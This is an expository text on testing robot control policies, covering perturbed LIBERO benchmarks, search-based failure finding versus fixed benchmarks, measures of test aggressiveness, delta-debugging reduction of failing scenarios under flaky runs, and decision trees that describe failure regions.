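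In both suites, the changes are in place before the robot starts moving. In LIBERO-MAX, released in September 2026, something changes during the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, took 5,600 cases from LIBERO-Plus and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO. They ran each case twice:

1. In the first run, nothing unexpected happens. The simulator records the robot's actions.
2. The second run replays those actions until the gripper comes near a designated object. Then one of eight events occurs, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing, and the robot has to continue from there.

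The runs with and without an event are identical until the event occurs, so the difference in success rate measures the event's effect. Events lowered the success rates of all fourteen models, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate with events, 66.9%, down from 80.3% without them. With events, it failed 1,336 cases it had solved without them and solved 264 it had failed.

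The next table puts these results beside LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores from Fei and colleagues and from *ΔWAM* (2026). The model versions may differ between the papers.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-MAX without event | LIBERO-MAX with event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 65.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 54.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 43.2% |
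| X-VLA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 62.6% | 37.7% |

On LIBERO, the four models score within 1.2 points of each other, and X-VLA leads. With events in LIBERO-MAX, their scores span 28 points and X-VLA is last. In the *ΔWAM* comparison, from October 2026, the paper's own model has the highest LIBERO-Plus score, 87.8%.

Comparable recent scores for LIBERO-PRO are harder to find, but LIBERO-MAX gives some indication. Even without an event, models did worse on cases from LIBERO-PRO than on those from LIBERO-Plus. SmolVLA, the weakest of the fourteen models, solved 0.4% of the cases with changed positions.

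### Why these suites lie between the two approaches

These suites' designers looked for difficult cases, as a search does, but not for the weaknesses of one particular robot. Those weaknesses differ a lot between models. When the camera shifted during the task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 12.4%, while HiMem-WAM's stayed at about 72.5%. HiMem-WAM lost nearly 40 points when the target or its destination moved. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when noise appeared in the image.

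LIBERO-MAX runs 1,000 cases of each event on every model. A search on X-VLA would soon concentrate on camera shifts and could find how small a shift still causes failure. A search on HiMem-WAM would move to other kinds of change.

The three suites also differ in how much their cases depend on robots' behavior. Zhou and colleagues designed their changes by hand after watching models fail. Fei and colleagues used the results of several models to drop easy cases, which is a weak form of searching for failures in the models of 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose their cases without looking at any model's results, although the timing of the event depends on when the robot's gripper gets close.

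LIBERO-Plus applies one kind of change at a time, while Q-DEG could alter 25 parameters together. This matters because changes can interact. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did consistently worse under pairs of changes than the separate effects would predict. LIBERO-Plus divides its seven kinds of change into 21 finer ones, which makes 210 possible pairs and 1,330 triples. A fixed suite can't cover many of these thoroughly, whereas a search can look for the worst combinations for one robot.

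### What random evaluation missed in 2018

An average over random conditions can also miss a robot's failures. Uesato and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two kinds of trained agent. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other was the standing humanoid, which failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. For random testing, they drew a track or starting pose from the usual distribution and ran the agent.

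Their search drew many candidates from that same distribution, 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. The failure predictor, trained on weaker versions of the agent, scored them all, and the simulator ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The search repeated this until the agent failed. For the median of five agents, the expected number of runs before a failure was:

| Task | Random testing | Predictor |
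|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median saving was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The advantage was smaller in computing time because training the humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes. With that training included, finding a failure took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours.

The agents were small by today's standards, but the result depends on how rare their failures were, not on their size. Every candidate came from the ordinary test distribution, so the agents failed without unusual conditions.

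The same predictor guides the importance sampling described earlier, which estimates how often an agent fails. The tester draws a starting condition *x* at random and tests the agent from it with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure from *x*. Using the square root minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are correct and runs from the same starting condition can end differently.

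Suppose 1% of starting poses lead to a fall 4% of the time and the rest 0.01% of the time. The tester accepts 20% of the dangerous poses and 1% of the others, so dangerous poses make up about 17% of the tests instead of 1%. To correct for this, the tester counts each fall from a dangerous pose as about 0.06 of a fall and each fall from another pose as about 1.2, which makes the expected result equal the true rate of about 0.05%. For the driving agent, this method needed 750 runs for a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true failure rate, compared with 11,000 random runs.

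Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. In the random evaluation, 36 versions never failed, so it could not rank those 36. The version they chose using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen using the random evaluation. Reliability went up and down during training, so the final version wasn't necessarily the best.

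### The case for fixed benchmarks

The main advantage of a benchmark over a search is that all robots face the same conditions, so testers can compare two robots case by case. Two separate searches might have no cases in common. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 cases from LIBERO-Plus. Among the cases with a changed camera, one version of JAM solved 71 that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. That is strong evidence of an improvement. A version built on a different network had counts of 31 and 28, which shows no clear difference.

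Other teams can also repeat a benchmark test. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the published LIBERO-PRO protocol, with 200 runs for each suite and type of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the model ABot-M0 solved 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus cases, or 80.0%, while the *ΔWAM* comparison gives ABot-M0 80.5%.

Scores don't always agree this well. The same comparison lists π0 at 53.6% and, in a rerun, at 69.4%. Because a benchmark's cases are fixed, an engineer can compare the two runs case by case to look for the reason. If two searches on the same robot gave such different failure rates, the random choices within the searches alone might explain the difference.

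Another advantage of a benchmark is that the tester knows how the designers chose the cases. The average therefore has a definite meaning, and statistical methods such as the sample-size bounds apply to random draws from the same conditions. This also allows smaller tests. Zhang and colleagues picked 800 of their 8,000 pairs without using any model's results, and all fourteen models scored within 2.4 points of their scores on the full set. By contrast, a tenth of the cases from a search could give a very different failure rate depending on whether they came from the beginning or the end of the search.

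Benchmark rankings are also harder to manipulate in one respect. A developer who reports that a search found few failures may have a good robot or a poor search. A developer can't improve a benchmark result by searching poorly, because the set of cases is public, but can still train the robot to do well on those cases.

Finally, a benchmark can reveal changes in ordinary performance that a search for failures does not measure, such as π0.5's small drop on the default tasks after the Q-DEG retraining.

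A benchmark's average failure rate depends on which cases its designers chose, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would fail in real use. In LIBERO-Plus, for example, the designers chose to change the camera in about 16% of cases, sometimes moving it as much as 75° around the scene. A robot whose camera is bolted to the wall will never face such a case. Some benchmark failures also come from the physics engine rather than the robot, which a later section covers.

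### Why failure rates from two searches are not comparable

Suppose robot A collides in 1% of all possible crossings and robot B in 5%. A's collisions all lie in one region. A search of 1,000 runs finds that region after 100 runs and stays there, and 80% of the remaining 900 runs end in a collision. B's collisions lie in several narrow strips. The search keeps finding a strip and losing it, so only 20% of its runs end in a collision. The failure rate in the search is therefore 72% for A and 20% for B, although B collides five times as often across all possible crossings.

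Both robots here faced the same search algorithm, with the same number of runs. If the algorithms differ too, the tester can't tell whether the robot or the search caused the difference in results. It would help to know which test is tougher, and *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) examines when tests can be ranked this way.

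Some search methods run the same scenarios as a benchmark but in a different order. If every possible robot behaviour is equally likely, no order is better than another on average. For example, with four scenarios that a robot either passes or fails, there are 16 possible robots. Whichever scenario the tester runs first, 8 of the 16 fail it. Of the 8 that pass, 4 fail whichever scenario comes second. Earlier results don't help the tester predict later ones, so choosing the order carefully has no benefit.

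Real robots, by contrast, usually behave similarly in similar scenarios, and searches exploit that. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't contradict the successes of search on particular robots, but it does imply that no order of tests is best for every robot. They illustrate this with simulations of two controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. One was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, while the other was weaker against pushes from a different side. A bigger push wasn't always more dangerous either. In one situation, the robot with the first controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell at 10.

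### Measuring how aggressive a test is

Tests that can disturb the robot in different ways can also be compared by how aggressive they are. Weng and colleagues start from the idea that a robot that survives the more aggressive of two tests from some starting state should also survive the milder one from that state. Ranking tests by failure rate or disturbance size doesn't guarantee this, so they compare the sets of starting states from which the robot survives each test.

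Their measure uses an "ε-almost safe set", Φ. This is a set of states that contains no failures and that the robot leaves with a probability of at most ε when it starts inside and faces a given test. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂,

which means that the robot is safe against test 2 wherever it is safe against test 1, and in some other states too. If each set contains states that the other lacks, neither test is more aggressive.

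Mapping both sets takes many runs, so Weng and colleagues propose a shortcut:

1. Map Φ₁, the safe set for the test that is presumably more aggressive.
2. Start runs at random states in Φ₁, but use test 2. If any run fails, test 1 isn't the more aggressive one.
3. If ln β / ln(1 − ε) runs in a row stay inside Φ₁, conclude with confidence 1 − β that test 1 is at least as aggressive. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this takes 917 runs.
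4. If some runs leave Φ₁ without failing, accept the same conclusion if the states they reached outside it are unlikely enough. Otherwise map Φ₂ as well and compare the sets.

One experiment used a simulated car that follows another vehicle and can change lanes. The vehicle in front used one of five strategies. Judged by failure rate in random trials, a strategy trained by an evolutionary algorithm was a harder test than a hand-written one that cuts in and brakes. The car crashed in 40.7% of runs against the trained strategy and 16.4% against the hand-written one.

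Comparing the safe sets shows that each strategy causes failures the other does not. In 31.5% of the state space, the car was safe against the hand-written strategy but not against the trained one. In another 7%, it was safe against the trained strategy but not against the hand-written one. In one such case, the other vehicle starts ten metres ahead in the next lane and is much faster. The trained strategy cuts in too early, and the car stops in time. The hand-written one waits longer and causes a crash. A tester who used only the trained strategy because of its higher failure rate would have missed this crash.

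The measure can't compare many pairs of tests, and the work of mapping the sets grows quickly with the number of variables. The car example had four variables, mapped at a coarse resolution of 5 metres and 5 metres per second. The measure also can't rank Q-DEG against CMA-ES, because both search the same 25 parameters and differ only in where they look first. To compare two robots, a tester can map both robots' safe sets against the same test.

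### Freezing found cases into a new benchmark

A tester can compare robots by saving the failing cases from a search and running them on each robot, but the comparison is biased against the robot used in the search. Suppose a search on robot A produced 100 collisions. Robot B avoids a collision in 70 of those cases, while A, if it behaves the same way every time, collides in all of them. This doesn't show that B is safer, because the search selected cases where A fails, not cases where B fails. Adding an equal number of cases from a search on B makes the comparison fairer, but a later robot C may pass nearly all of them and fail in ways that neither A nor B did.

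Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they replayed the starting conditions that had made each agent fail during training on the finished agent. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to produce a fall, compared with 33 for the predictor. One of the five humanoids passed every saved case but still fell in other situations, so an agent can learn to handle the saved cases while other failures remain. For the driving agents, fewer than 20 saved tracks were suitable, and none of them caused a crash.

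Fei and colleagues graded the cases in LIBERO-Plus by how many of four 2025 models solved them, so the highest difficulty level contains the cases that all four failed. These may not be the hardest cases for a 2026 model. The team's retraining experiment also shows that a score can rise unevenly. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and extra objects, but not varied starting poses. Success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

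Frozen cases are still useful for checking that an old fault hasn't come back after a software update, but the developer has to run the search again to find the new version's own faults.

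## Reducing a failing case to a minimal counterexample

A failing scenario found by search usually contains much more than is needed for the failure. For instance, a box in a corner that the robot never visits doesn't affect the fitness function, so nothing in the search removes it, and the algorithm copies it into the next generation along with the parts that cause the failure. Every room that AmbieGen evolves has 50 walls, though only two or three of them may make the robot stall.

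*Causality-Driven Test Case Minimisation for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Foster, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of an artificial pancreas and a water treatment plant. Random mutation leaves irrelevant events in a test, which makes the cause of the failure harder to trace. A test suite can also fill up with tests that expose the same fault and differ only in irrelevant events. When an earlier project removed such events, its suite was four orders of magnitude smaller than a conventional one and contained over twice as many structurally different ways to reach the same failures.

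Testers can reduce a failing case by removing part of the scenario, running it again and checking whether the robot still fails. Repeating this until removing anything else would stop the failure gives a minimal counterexample. Reduction starts from a case already known to fail, whereas the minimal fault sets of 1993 came from a search for small sets.

### Removing elements and weakening disturbances

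A tester can make a failing scenario smaller by removing elements, such as a box or a sensor fault, or by making one of them milder.

Weakening is simple if only one number changes. Suppose a walking robot stays upright without a push and falls when pushed with 40 newtons. The tester tries 20 newtons (it stays up), then 30 (it falls), then 25 (it falls), so the robot starts to fall somewhere between 20 and 25. Each further test halves the interval. This search approaches the weakest push that causes a fall only if stronger pushes are always worse, which wasn't true of the two-legged robot Cassie. A tester who sees the robot stay up at 20 newtons never tries 10, and would miss a fall there.

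Removing elements is harder because there are so many combinations. Suppose a search has found a collision in the delivery robot's corridor, in a scenario with these eight elements:

| | Element | | Element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor slopes down | 5 | robot carries a heavy load |
| 2 | floor is wet | 6 | cabinet hides a doorway |
| 3 | pedestrian steps out of the doorway | 7 | second pedestrian, far behind the robot |
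| 4 | box stands by the wall | 8 | one lamp is out |

The robot collides only if elements 3 and 6 are both present. The engineer doesn't know this yet, and there are 254 combinations to try besides the full scenario and the empty one.

### Delta debugging

The standard method for reducing a failing case is delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for ordinary software in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). In their best-known example, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Their program cut the actions to 3 and the page to one line in 139 test runs, which took 35 minutes.

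The algorithm, called ddmin, works like this:

1. Divide the elements into groups, starting with two.
2. Run each group by itself. If one of them still fails, throw away everything else and start again with that group.
3. If none fails, run the scenario with one group left out at a time. If it still fails without some group, drop that group and repeat from step 2 with the remaining groups.
4. If that doesn't help either, double the number of groups, so that each becomes smaller, and repeat from step 2.
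5. Stop when every group is a single element and no test in steps 2 and 3 fails.

On the corridor scenario, skipping combinations that it has already run, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| What it tries | Elements present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each half alone | 1234; 5678 | both pass |
| Each quarter alone | 12; 34; 56; 78 | all pass |
| One quarter left out | 345678 | fails, so 1 and 2 go |
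| Another pair left out | 3478; 3456 | passes; fails, so 7 and 8 go |
| Each element alone | 3; 4; 5; 6 | all pass |
| One element left out | 456; 356 | passes; fails, so 4 goes |
| Another element left out | 36 | fails, so 5 goes |

The algorithm has already run elements 3 and 6 separately, and both runs passed, so it stops. After 16 tests it has reduced the scenario to a pedestrian and a cabinet.

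Testing a small group of elements alone shrinks the case quickly if the group fails, but small groups are less likely to fail. Leaving out a small group and testing the rest is more likely to preserve the failure, but removes less. Zeller shows in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* that the algorithm needs at most *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* elements, or 88 for eight elements. If one element alone causes the failure, the algorithm behaves like a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, or 6 for eight elements.

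Each test of a robot is a whole run, which can be expensive. The water treatment plant that Foster and colleagues used costs up to $350 an hour to operate. Their method, CausalCut, therefore first estimates from existing logs which events contributed to the failure, and removes the others without running any tests. If the shortened test no longer reproduces the failure, CausalCut puts events back, starting with those that probably mattered most, until the failure returns. Compared with removing events one at a time, CausalCut was 17% more cost-efficient on average for the artificial pancreas. The gain was only 2.8% for the water plant because, for more than half of the events, the logs didn't contain enough data to estimate the effect.

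### What 1-minimality guarantees

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that it fails and that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. The pair {3, 6} meets this condition, and in this example it is also the smallest failing set.

That isn't guaranteed. Suppose the same robot has weaker brakes, so that it also runs into the closed door at the end of the corridor if it carries a heavy load down a wet slope. The oracle counts any contact as a failure, so the scenario now fails with either {3, 6} or {1, 2, 5}. As before, the halves and quarters all pass by themselves. What happens next depends on which quarter the algorithm leaves out first:

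- If it starts at the front of the list, it leaves out elements 1 and 2. The robot still hits the pedestrian, and the algorithm ends with {3, 6}.
- If it starts at the back, it leaves out 7 and 8, and then 3 and 4. The robot still hits the door, and the algorithm ends with {1, 2, 5}.

Both results are 1-minimal, although one has three elements and the other has two. To be sure of finding the smallest failing set, the tester may have to run nearly every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra element.

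A 1-minimal result can contain elements that aren't needed to cause the failure. Suppose a robot falls over if it drives across two bumps in a row. It carries a crate on each side, and with only one crate it leans, so a tilt sensor stops it before it reaches the bumps. If the list is first bump, left crate, second bump, right crate, then the test passes with either half of the list, with any single element, and with any three. The algorithm therefore returns all four elements, because it never tests the two bumps without the crates, which would be enough to make the robot fall.

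Larger inputs can produce more leftovers of this kind. *Iterating the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm* (2022) describes running ddmin repeatedly on its own output until nothing changes. On a public set of software tests, with single characters as the elements, the final output was 67.94% smaller on average than the output of the first run. A tester with time left can therefore run the reduction again, although in the crate example this wouldn't help unless the order of the list also changed.

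### Narrowing down a difference

Zeller also describes a faster algorithm that looks for one important element instead of a complete minimal set. It keeps one passing scenario and one failing scenario, and brings them closer together by testing scenarios in between. Each scenario that passes or fails replaces the one with the same result.

For the original corridor scenario, this takes five tests instead of 16. It ends with a scenario containing elements 5 to 8, which passes, and one that adds only element 3, the pedestrian, which fails. Both scenarios contain the cabinet, a load, a second pedestrian and a broken lamp, so an engineer who looks only at the difference may not notice that the cabinet matters.

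The faster algorithm saves more tests when the input is long. One of the programs Zeller tested, a filter for underlined text, crashed on 516 printable characters in a row. The faster algorithm took 12 to 22 tests to find a passing input and a failing one that differed by one character, while ddmin needed 2,307 to 7,138. The algorithm finds the length at which a buffer overflows in much the same way as it would find how hard a push makes a robot fall.

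### Reducing one failure and ending up with another

In the second corridor example, the search may have reported a collision with the pedestrian. If the reduction ends with {1, 2, 5}, the engineer instead gets a scenario in which the robot hits a door, because the oracle accepts any collision.

When Zeller reduced a crashing input to flex, a program that generates text scanners, the result had 2,121 characters if any crash counted as a failure and 6,749 if the crash also had to happen at the same point in the code as the original. The shorter input apparently triggered a different fault. A comparison that requires every detail of the original run to match is too strict, because only the complete original scenario can pass it.

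A robot's crash has no line number, so testers have to describe the failure in other terms. Von Stein and Elbaum, in *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, compared the robot's position and orientation. They placed a Husky, a wheeled robot, in simulated environments such as a ditch between two roads and a pile of loose boards. Their algorithm grouped objects that stood close together, or that the robot passed at about the same time, and removed whole groups. It removed an average of 78% of the objects while preserving the original failure.

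Physical objects can also depend on each other in ways that lines of text don't. If a plank leans against a wall and the algorithm removes the wall, the plank falls, and the robot faces a new scenario instead of a smaller one. Von Stein and Elbaum note that their algorithm can't recognise this kind of dependence.

### When identical runs end differently

Delta debugging assumes that a scenario that fails once will fail every time. This is false for many robot simulations, as a later section explains, and the algorithm then removes some parts of the scenario that contribute to the failure and keeps some that don't.

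Suppose the pedestrian and the cabinet cause a collision in only 60% of runs. On its way to {3, 6}, the algorithm relied on four scenarios failing. The probability that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. In the other 87% of attempts, at least one passes by chance. The algorithm then treats something it removed from that scenario as necessary, puts it back, and may end with a result that includes unnecessary elements.

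Mistaking an unrelated failure for the original one is worse. Suppose the robot also collides in 5% of runs for some other reason. Twelve of the 16 tests should pass, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If one does, the algorithm removes the pedestrian or the cabinet and continues with a scenario that no longer contains the original problem.

When a reduced scenario passed or failed in a different way from the original, Von Stein and Elbaum reran it three times and kept the reduction if the original failure appeared. This makes them less likely to reject a reduction that can still produce the failure, but doesn't eliminate the mistake. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of not appearing in four runs. Because a single matching failure is enough to keep a reduction, the final scenario may also fail much less often than the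 original did.

### Reduction with repeated runs

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) replaces the single verdict with a comparison between two sets of runs. The method shortens a long test from the front to find the latest starting point that still leads to the same failure.

They illustrate it with a Leo Rover, the small robot that follows a track. The rover passes 20 recorded waypoints and leaves the track at the 17th. The method first discards the last three, which came after the failure. It then starts the rover at waypoint 9, with the position and heading recorded there, and the rover still leaves the track. The same happens from waypoint 13. From waypoint 15 the rover stays on the track, so the method tries waypoint 14, and the rover leaves the track again. The reduced case is the stretch from waypoint 14 to 17.

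To decide whether a shorter case still shows "the same failure", the method goes through these steps:

1. It runs the original test 30 times and groups the failures by their measurements, such as the place where the rover left the track. By default, the largest group becomes the target.
2. It runs the shorter case 30 times and counts how many runs end in the target failure.
3. It compares the odds, meaning the number of runs with the target failure divided by the number without it. The odds for the original may be at most 1.68 times the odds for the shorter case.
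4. It compares the measurements of the failures with a statistical test (Mann–Whitney) and accepts the shorter case if the test finds no significant difference.

For example, if the original test produced the target failure in 18 of 30 runs, its odds are 18/12, or 1.5. A shorter case that produces it in 15 of 30 runs has odds of 1, so the ratio of the original odds to the new odds is 1.5, which is acceptable. If the shorter case produces it in 14 runs, the ratio is 1.71, and the method rejects the case.

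One common grouping algorithm divided the rover's failures into three groups although the exit points differed by only about 5 centimetres, so Valle and colleagues used another, which put them in one group. They acknowledge that the last step is weak when only a few runs reproduce the failure. The test then has little chance of detecting a difference, and the method may accept a case that fails in a different way.

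Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a second, speculative version of the method starts by running each candidate only once. If that run ends in the target failure, with measurements in the normal range for the original, the method provisionally accepts the candidate and cuts it in half again. If the run doesn't show the failure, the method runs the candidate 30 times. If the candidate doesn't pass this check, the method goes back through earlier candidates until one does. The final result also gets the full check. If five cuts in a row succeed, the first version needs 150 runs, while the speculative version needs 5 single runs and one check of 30. Rolling back wrong cuts uses up part of this saving.

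A third version tries to restart the test at moments when the system is stable, such as when all the lifts are standing still. This idea comes from *Applying and Extending the Delta Debugging Algorithm for Elevator Dispatching Algorithms* (Valle, Arrieta and Arratibel, 2023), an earlier study of lifts whose behaviour was repeatable.

### Results for lifts, a rover and a robot arm

Valle and colleagues tested the method on three systems that are unpredictable for different reasons:

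- The lift manufacturer Orona supplied software that decides which lift answers each call. The software uses a genetic algorithm, so it may assign the lifts differently on each run. The tests were six full days of traffic in two buildings, with between 3,105 and 6,558 passengers each.
- A neural network steered the simulated Leo Rover around circuits modelled on the Formula 1 tracks at Barcelona, Imola and Las Vegas. The timing of images and messages varied from run to run, as did the simulated physics.
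- GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, controlled simulated robots in five tasks. Three were long, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The model starts from random noise each time it generates movements.

The next table gives average results for the version that uses stable states, with 30 runs per check. The share removed is a fraction of the running time before the failure.

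| System | Share removed | Reduced case reproduces the failure | Time per reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six days | 83–96% | 95–100% of runs | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| GR00T, three long tasks | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

In the main experiment, where each version reduced each case ten times, the speculative version had a median reproduction rate of 100% on two of the three rover circuits and above 80% on the third.

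The 93% for GR00T reflects a limit that the researchers set. They didn't let the method go below a minimum number of actions, and every reduction of the long tasks reached that minimum. With 720 actions in the full test, 93% leaves 50, and a still shorter case might fail too. Failures to finish in time pose another problem, because if the robot restarts shortly before the deadline and the clock isn't reset, even a perfect robot may be unable to finish.

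Speculation saved time, but not everywhere. The speculative version had a lower median time than the first version on all six lift tests and all three circuits. The difference was statistically significant on two lift tests, one circuit and three of the five GR00T tasks. With only ten reductions per case, a real saving could easily fail to reach significance. The benefit was clearest when the failure came late, because each avoided run was long. Restarting from stable states added little further benefit. It sped up one GR00T task significantly, but on one lift test it made reduction take 43 minutes longer on average.

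The number of runs per check also matters. On the second circuit, the reduced cases reproduced the failure only 56% of the time on average with checks of 10 runs, compared with 100% with checks of 30. Checks of 40 runs took over three times as long as checks of 30 and removed only 33% of the test instead of 78%. For the lifts, 20 runs were about as good as 30.

### Why reduced cases fail more reliably

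The reduced cases generally reproduced the failure more often than the original tests did, so an engineer who wants to examine a failure doesn't have to wait for a run in which it happens. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variations have less time to accumulate in a short run, so runs that start identically drift apart less.

The way the method restarts the rover probably also contributes. Suppose the rover approaches a bend at a bad angle in half of its laps and leaves the track in 90% of those laps. The full lap reproduces the failure in 45% of runs, while a reduced case that starts the rover at the bad angle reproduces it in 90%. The reduced case is better for studying what happens in the bend, but it omits whatever causes the bad angle, and that cause may be what needs fixing.

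The acceptance rule also favours cases that fail reliably. It rejects a shorter case that fails much less often than the original, but never rejects one for failing more often. Reliability would therefore probably increase somewhat even if short runs were no more predictable than long ones.

### Does a minimal case identify the cause?

An engineer has some basis for reading the elements of a minimal case as the causes of the failure. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred, and argue that only an experiment can establish that an event is a cause. Delta debugging performs such experiments. In the first corridor example, the collision disappears if the engineer removes either the pedestrian or the cabinet from the full scenario, so both are causes by this definition.

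In the second example, no single element is a cause under the definition, because removing any one of them still leaves a collision. The robot in the full scenario runs into the door if the pedestrian is removed, and hits the pedestrian if the slope is removed. After the reduction to {3, 6}, however, removing the pedestrian does prevent the failure. The reduction therefore proves that the pedestrian is necessary in the reduced scenario, not that the pedestrian is necessary in the original one.

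The rover's results are further from identifying a cause. Valle and colleagues don't claim that they are 1-minimal, since the method only looks for a later starting point and its verdicts depend on chance. For each of the three versions of the method on each of the three circuits, ten reductions of the same failing case ended in ten different lengths. On the Barcelona circuit, the starting positions also differed every time. The failure is unlikely to have ten different causes. More likely, the decisive conditions arise close to where the rover leaves the track, and chance determines how much of the approach each reduction keeps. Each result is still solid evidence that the rover usually leaves the track when it starts from that position and heading in that simulator, though other starting points also lead to the failure.

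An engineer can learn from such differences by running the reduction several times. If the results overlap, the shared part deserves attention first. If they have nothing in common, like {3, 6} and {1, 2, 5}, there are probably two separate problems. In that case, Zeller advises fixing the first problem, running the original test again and reducing it again if it still fails.

A minimal case also describes only the scenario, while the fault is usually in the robot. From "pedestrian and cabinet", an engineer can't tell whether the camera missed the pedestrian, the planner reacted too late or the robot was driving too fast for what it could see. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out that in self-driving software, errors in many components can lead to the same violation. People who know the system well can sometimes infer likely causes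 from the reduced cases, as experienced engineers did in the earlier lift study, according to Valle and colleagues. Other methods treat finding the cause as a separate task. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes one that first cuts the irrelevant parts of a recording before and after the failure, then analyses which of the remaining events contributed to it.

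## From a failing case to its cause in the whole system

To find the fault that a minimal failing case exposes, testers run similar scenarios and map the failure region around it. They look for a rule that describes this region and use it to form a hypothesis about the cause. Then they change only the suspected cause and test again.

### Mapping the region around one failure

In the corridor, the search found a collision with a pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s and steps out after 8.6 seconds. Trying other speeds and start times gives this failure region:

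| Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Start times that end in a collision (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 to 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 to 9.7 |
| 2.0 | 8.9 to 10.1 |

An engineer might suspect that the robot reacts too slowly. To test this, the engineer cuts the reaction time from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds and changes nothing else. The original case now passes with 5 centimetres to spare, which seems to confirm the suspicion.

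The rest of the region doesn't support it. Walking pedestrians still get hit if they step out between 8.7 and 9.7 seconds, so the faster reaction removed less than a quarter of the dangerous start times. In most failing cases, the pedestrian steps out so close to the robot that braking sooner doesn't prevent contact. The original case was misleading because it lay near the edge of the region, where a small improvement prevents the collision.

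With two parameters, a tester can map the region by trying a grid of values. With more parameters, a grid soon takes too many runs, so the tester needs a way to concentrate runs on the parts of the space where failures occur.

### Describing failures with decision trees

*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) combined an evolutionary search with decision trees. A decision tree sorts scenarios into groups through a series of questions, such as whether the road is curved. An algorithm chooses each question so that the answers separate failing scenarios from passing ones as well as possible. The answers leading to each group then give a list of the conditions its scenarios share.

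The system under test was an automated emergency brake from the Luxembourg company IEE. The search could vary the weather, fog, visibility and road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. A run counted as a failure if the system detected, with more than 50% certainty, a pedestrian in front of the car, and the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 km/h. These are failures of the whole run, since the vision component had recognised the pedestrian.

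The method works as follows:

1. Start with 100 varied scenarios and run a genetic algorithm on them for five generations.
2. Build a decision tree from all scenarios simulated so far.
3. Find the groups in which more than half of the scenarios failed, and run the genetic algorithm for another five generations inside each of them.
4. Rebuild the tree with the new results and repeat until the time runs out.

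An early tree narrowed down the failures like this:

| Conditions | Scenarios | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21% |
| Curve with a radius of 10 to 40 m | 564 | 41% |
| Same curves, pedestrian's direction below 218.6° | 412 | 51% |
| Same curves and directions, pedestrian at 7.2 km/h or faster | 230 | 69% |

On the other roads, only 2% of scenarios failed. The last row describes a region that covers about a quarter of the scenario space. After more rounds of search, a tree built from 3,367 scenarios described three regions that each covered only 2% or 3% of the space, and between 63% and 83% of the scenarios in them failed. The search had picked the scenarios, so the percentages that failed are not failure rates for such roads.

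Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the method and an ordinary genetic algorithm 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. The search found 731 distinct failing scenarios with the trees and 411 without them. With the trees, it produced more distinct scenarios overall (1,045 against 708), and a higher share of them failed (70% against 58%).

As the search went on, the average size of the regions fell from 17.2% of the scenario space to 3.5%, and the share of failing scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. The researchers measured this accuracy on the scenarios they had used to build the trees, so the 89% doesn't show how well a tree predicts new failures. A tester can check that by running new random scenarios inside a region and just outside it.

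Three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the study, looked at the regions from the best-fitting tree. They found the conditions easy to understand and had a plausible explanation for them. On a tight curve, a pedestrian enters the camera's field of view late, which leaves little time to brake. The engineers suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning for the driver to slow down.

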